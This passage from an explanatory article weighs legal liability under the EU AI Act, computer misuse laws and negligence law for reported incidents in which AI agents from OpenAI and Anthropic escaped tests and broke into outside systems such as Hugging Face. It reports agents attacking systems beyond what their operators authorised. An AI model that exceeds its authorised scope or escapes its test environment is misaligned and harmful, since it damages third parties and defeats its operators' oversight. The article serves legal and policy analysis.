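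A project can at least publish a security contact that a person checks, so that warnings are easy to deliver. It should also keep its access logs, because the operator of an auditing agent may need them to find out what the agent did.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission had not opened formal investigations of OpenAI or Anthropic, although some news reports already referred to investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

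OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about the July incidents before publishing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office first formally requested information after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

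The main legal dispute is over an exemption for research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers these incidents because they happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission won't enforce the act during testing, but the act applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies may have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

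The act supports parts of both positions. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The exemption also looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the unreleased model that did most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

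This dispute matters less for an AI code auditor that customers are using, because its model is normally on the market already. The provider couldn't easily claim that a customer's audit was research. The duty to report would still fall mainly on the provider, which may not know what went wrong on a customer's machine.

If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the fine wouldn't compensate the projects that the agents attacked. The Commission can also interview staff, and it is adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026). MLex (2026) reports that some lawmakers and legal experts want to know whether the act needs updating to cover models still in testing.

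### Who is liable when nobody ordered the attack?

Computer misuse laws punish people and companies, not AI agents, so a prosecutor has to show what the people running the agent intended or knew. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the offender must intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, likewise covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

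These laws are easy to apply when a customer points an AI tester at a project's server without permission, because the customer intended the access and using an agent to get it is no defence. They are hard to apply when the customer authorised an attack on a test copy and the agent attacked somebody else's system without being told to. The operator may have been careless, but these offences require intent.

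Warnings could change that, because an operator that learns its agents are breaking into outside systems and lets them continue will find it harder to argue that it didn't know. It is unclear how much an operator must know, or whether a court would ever treat the agent's own plan as the operator's intent. Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents includes a Hugging Face lawsuit, so a court may eventually have to answer some of these questions.

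A victim can also sue for compensation. The US statute allows civil claims, usually when the loss reaches at least $5,000 within a year, but it rules out claims for negligently designed software. That could protect a model's maker more than a company that ran the model carelessly. Ordinary negligence law doesn't require intent, but the victim must show that the operator owed them a duty of care. Courts in Britain and the US often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as the hours a maintainer spends checking whether an agent got in.

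New EU rules on defective products will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They don't require proof of fault, but only individuals can claim, and damage to data used for work doesn't count, so they would do little to help a company like Hugging Face. The European Commission also proposed a law to make claims over harm from AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.
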